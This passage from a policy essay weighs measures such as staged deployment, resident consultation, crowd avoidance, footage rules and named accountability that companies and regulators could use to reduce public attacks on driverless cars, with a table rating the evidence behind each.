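Companies and regulators can apply some of this on the street. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have measured the effect of something similar on people's attitudes or on ordinary crime. They have not measured the effect of any of these choices on attacks against AI.

| Choice | What it could involve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Add cars in stages, with each stage depending on published results from the last | Plausible |
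| Area | Consult residents before starting, and let their answer change the plan | Tested, for attitudes to wind farms |
| Payment | Share revenue with the places that host the service | Tested, with mixed results |
| Jobs | Offer work or training to displaced drivers | Tested, for street violence |
| Crowds | Keep cars away from large gatherings, and restore service promptly afterwards | Plausible |
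| Recordings | Publish the rules on who can see footage | Plausible |
| Complaints | Give a reply by a fixed date, and report what changed | Plausible |
| Responsibility | Name a person who must answer for harm | Plausible, with a risk to that person |

Lurie's slogan "prove it before you deploy it" needs a definition of proof if it is to guide the pace of deployment. A regulator could let a company double its fleet once its cars had blocked fewer than an agreed number of streets over six months. Residents could then see why more cars were arriving. Caprettini and Voth would probably object to slower growth, but a limit tied to performance would not hold back a company whose cars worked well.

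The choice of area can itself create a grievance, as Waymo found in the Mission District. A company that withdraws its cars for a protest could announce in advance when the cars will return.

Keeping driverless cars away from crowds protects passengers and bystanders and removes an easy target. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials order the cars out of an area, so the decision is not left to the company alone. Crowds also form without notice, so passengers may need a way to respond from inside the car. One passenger, Watson, could not sound the horn while two men broke the windscreen in front of him. A horn button and a direct line to the police would be cheap to add, though nobody knows how an attacker would react to the noise.

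Cameras may deter some vandals. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza et al., 2019) pooled 40 years of studies and found 13 percent less crime where cameras operated than in comparable places without them, but no significant effect on violent crime. Most of the cameras studied were fixed in car parks, town centres and housing estates, and a camera on a moving car may also provoke people who fear surveillance. A company could address that fear by publishing how many police requests for footage it receives and how many it grants. It could also promise footage to any passenger who is attacked.

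A complaint route does little good unless the people who receive complaints can change something. The neighbours of the Santa Monica charging station wanted the beeping to stop so they could sleep, and a polite reply would not have stopped it. Residents in the wind farm survey likewise cared about influencing the outcome as well as having a say.

Naming a responsible person would narrow Veilleux-Lepage's accountability gap, but a named person is easier to find, as Gibson's case shows. A company can reduce the danger by naming an office holder with a business address, giving that person a deputy, and accepting legal liability itself. The same approach would suit AI that isn't visible on the street. For example, a benefits agency that uses an algorithm could put on every refusal the name of an official who can overturn it and a telephone number that the official's staff answer.
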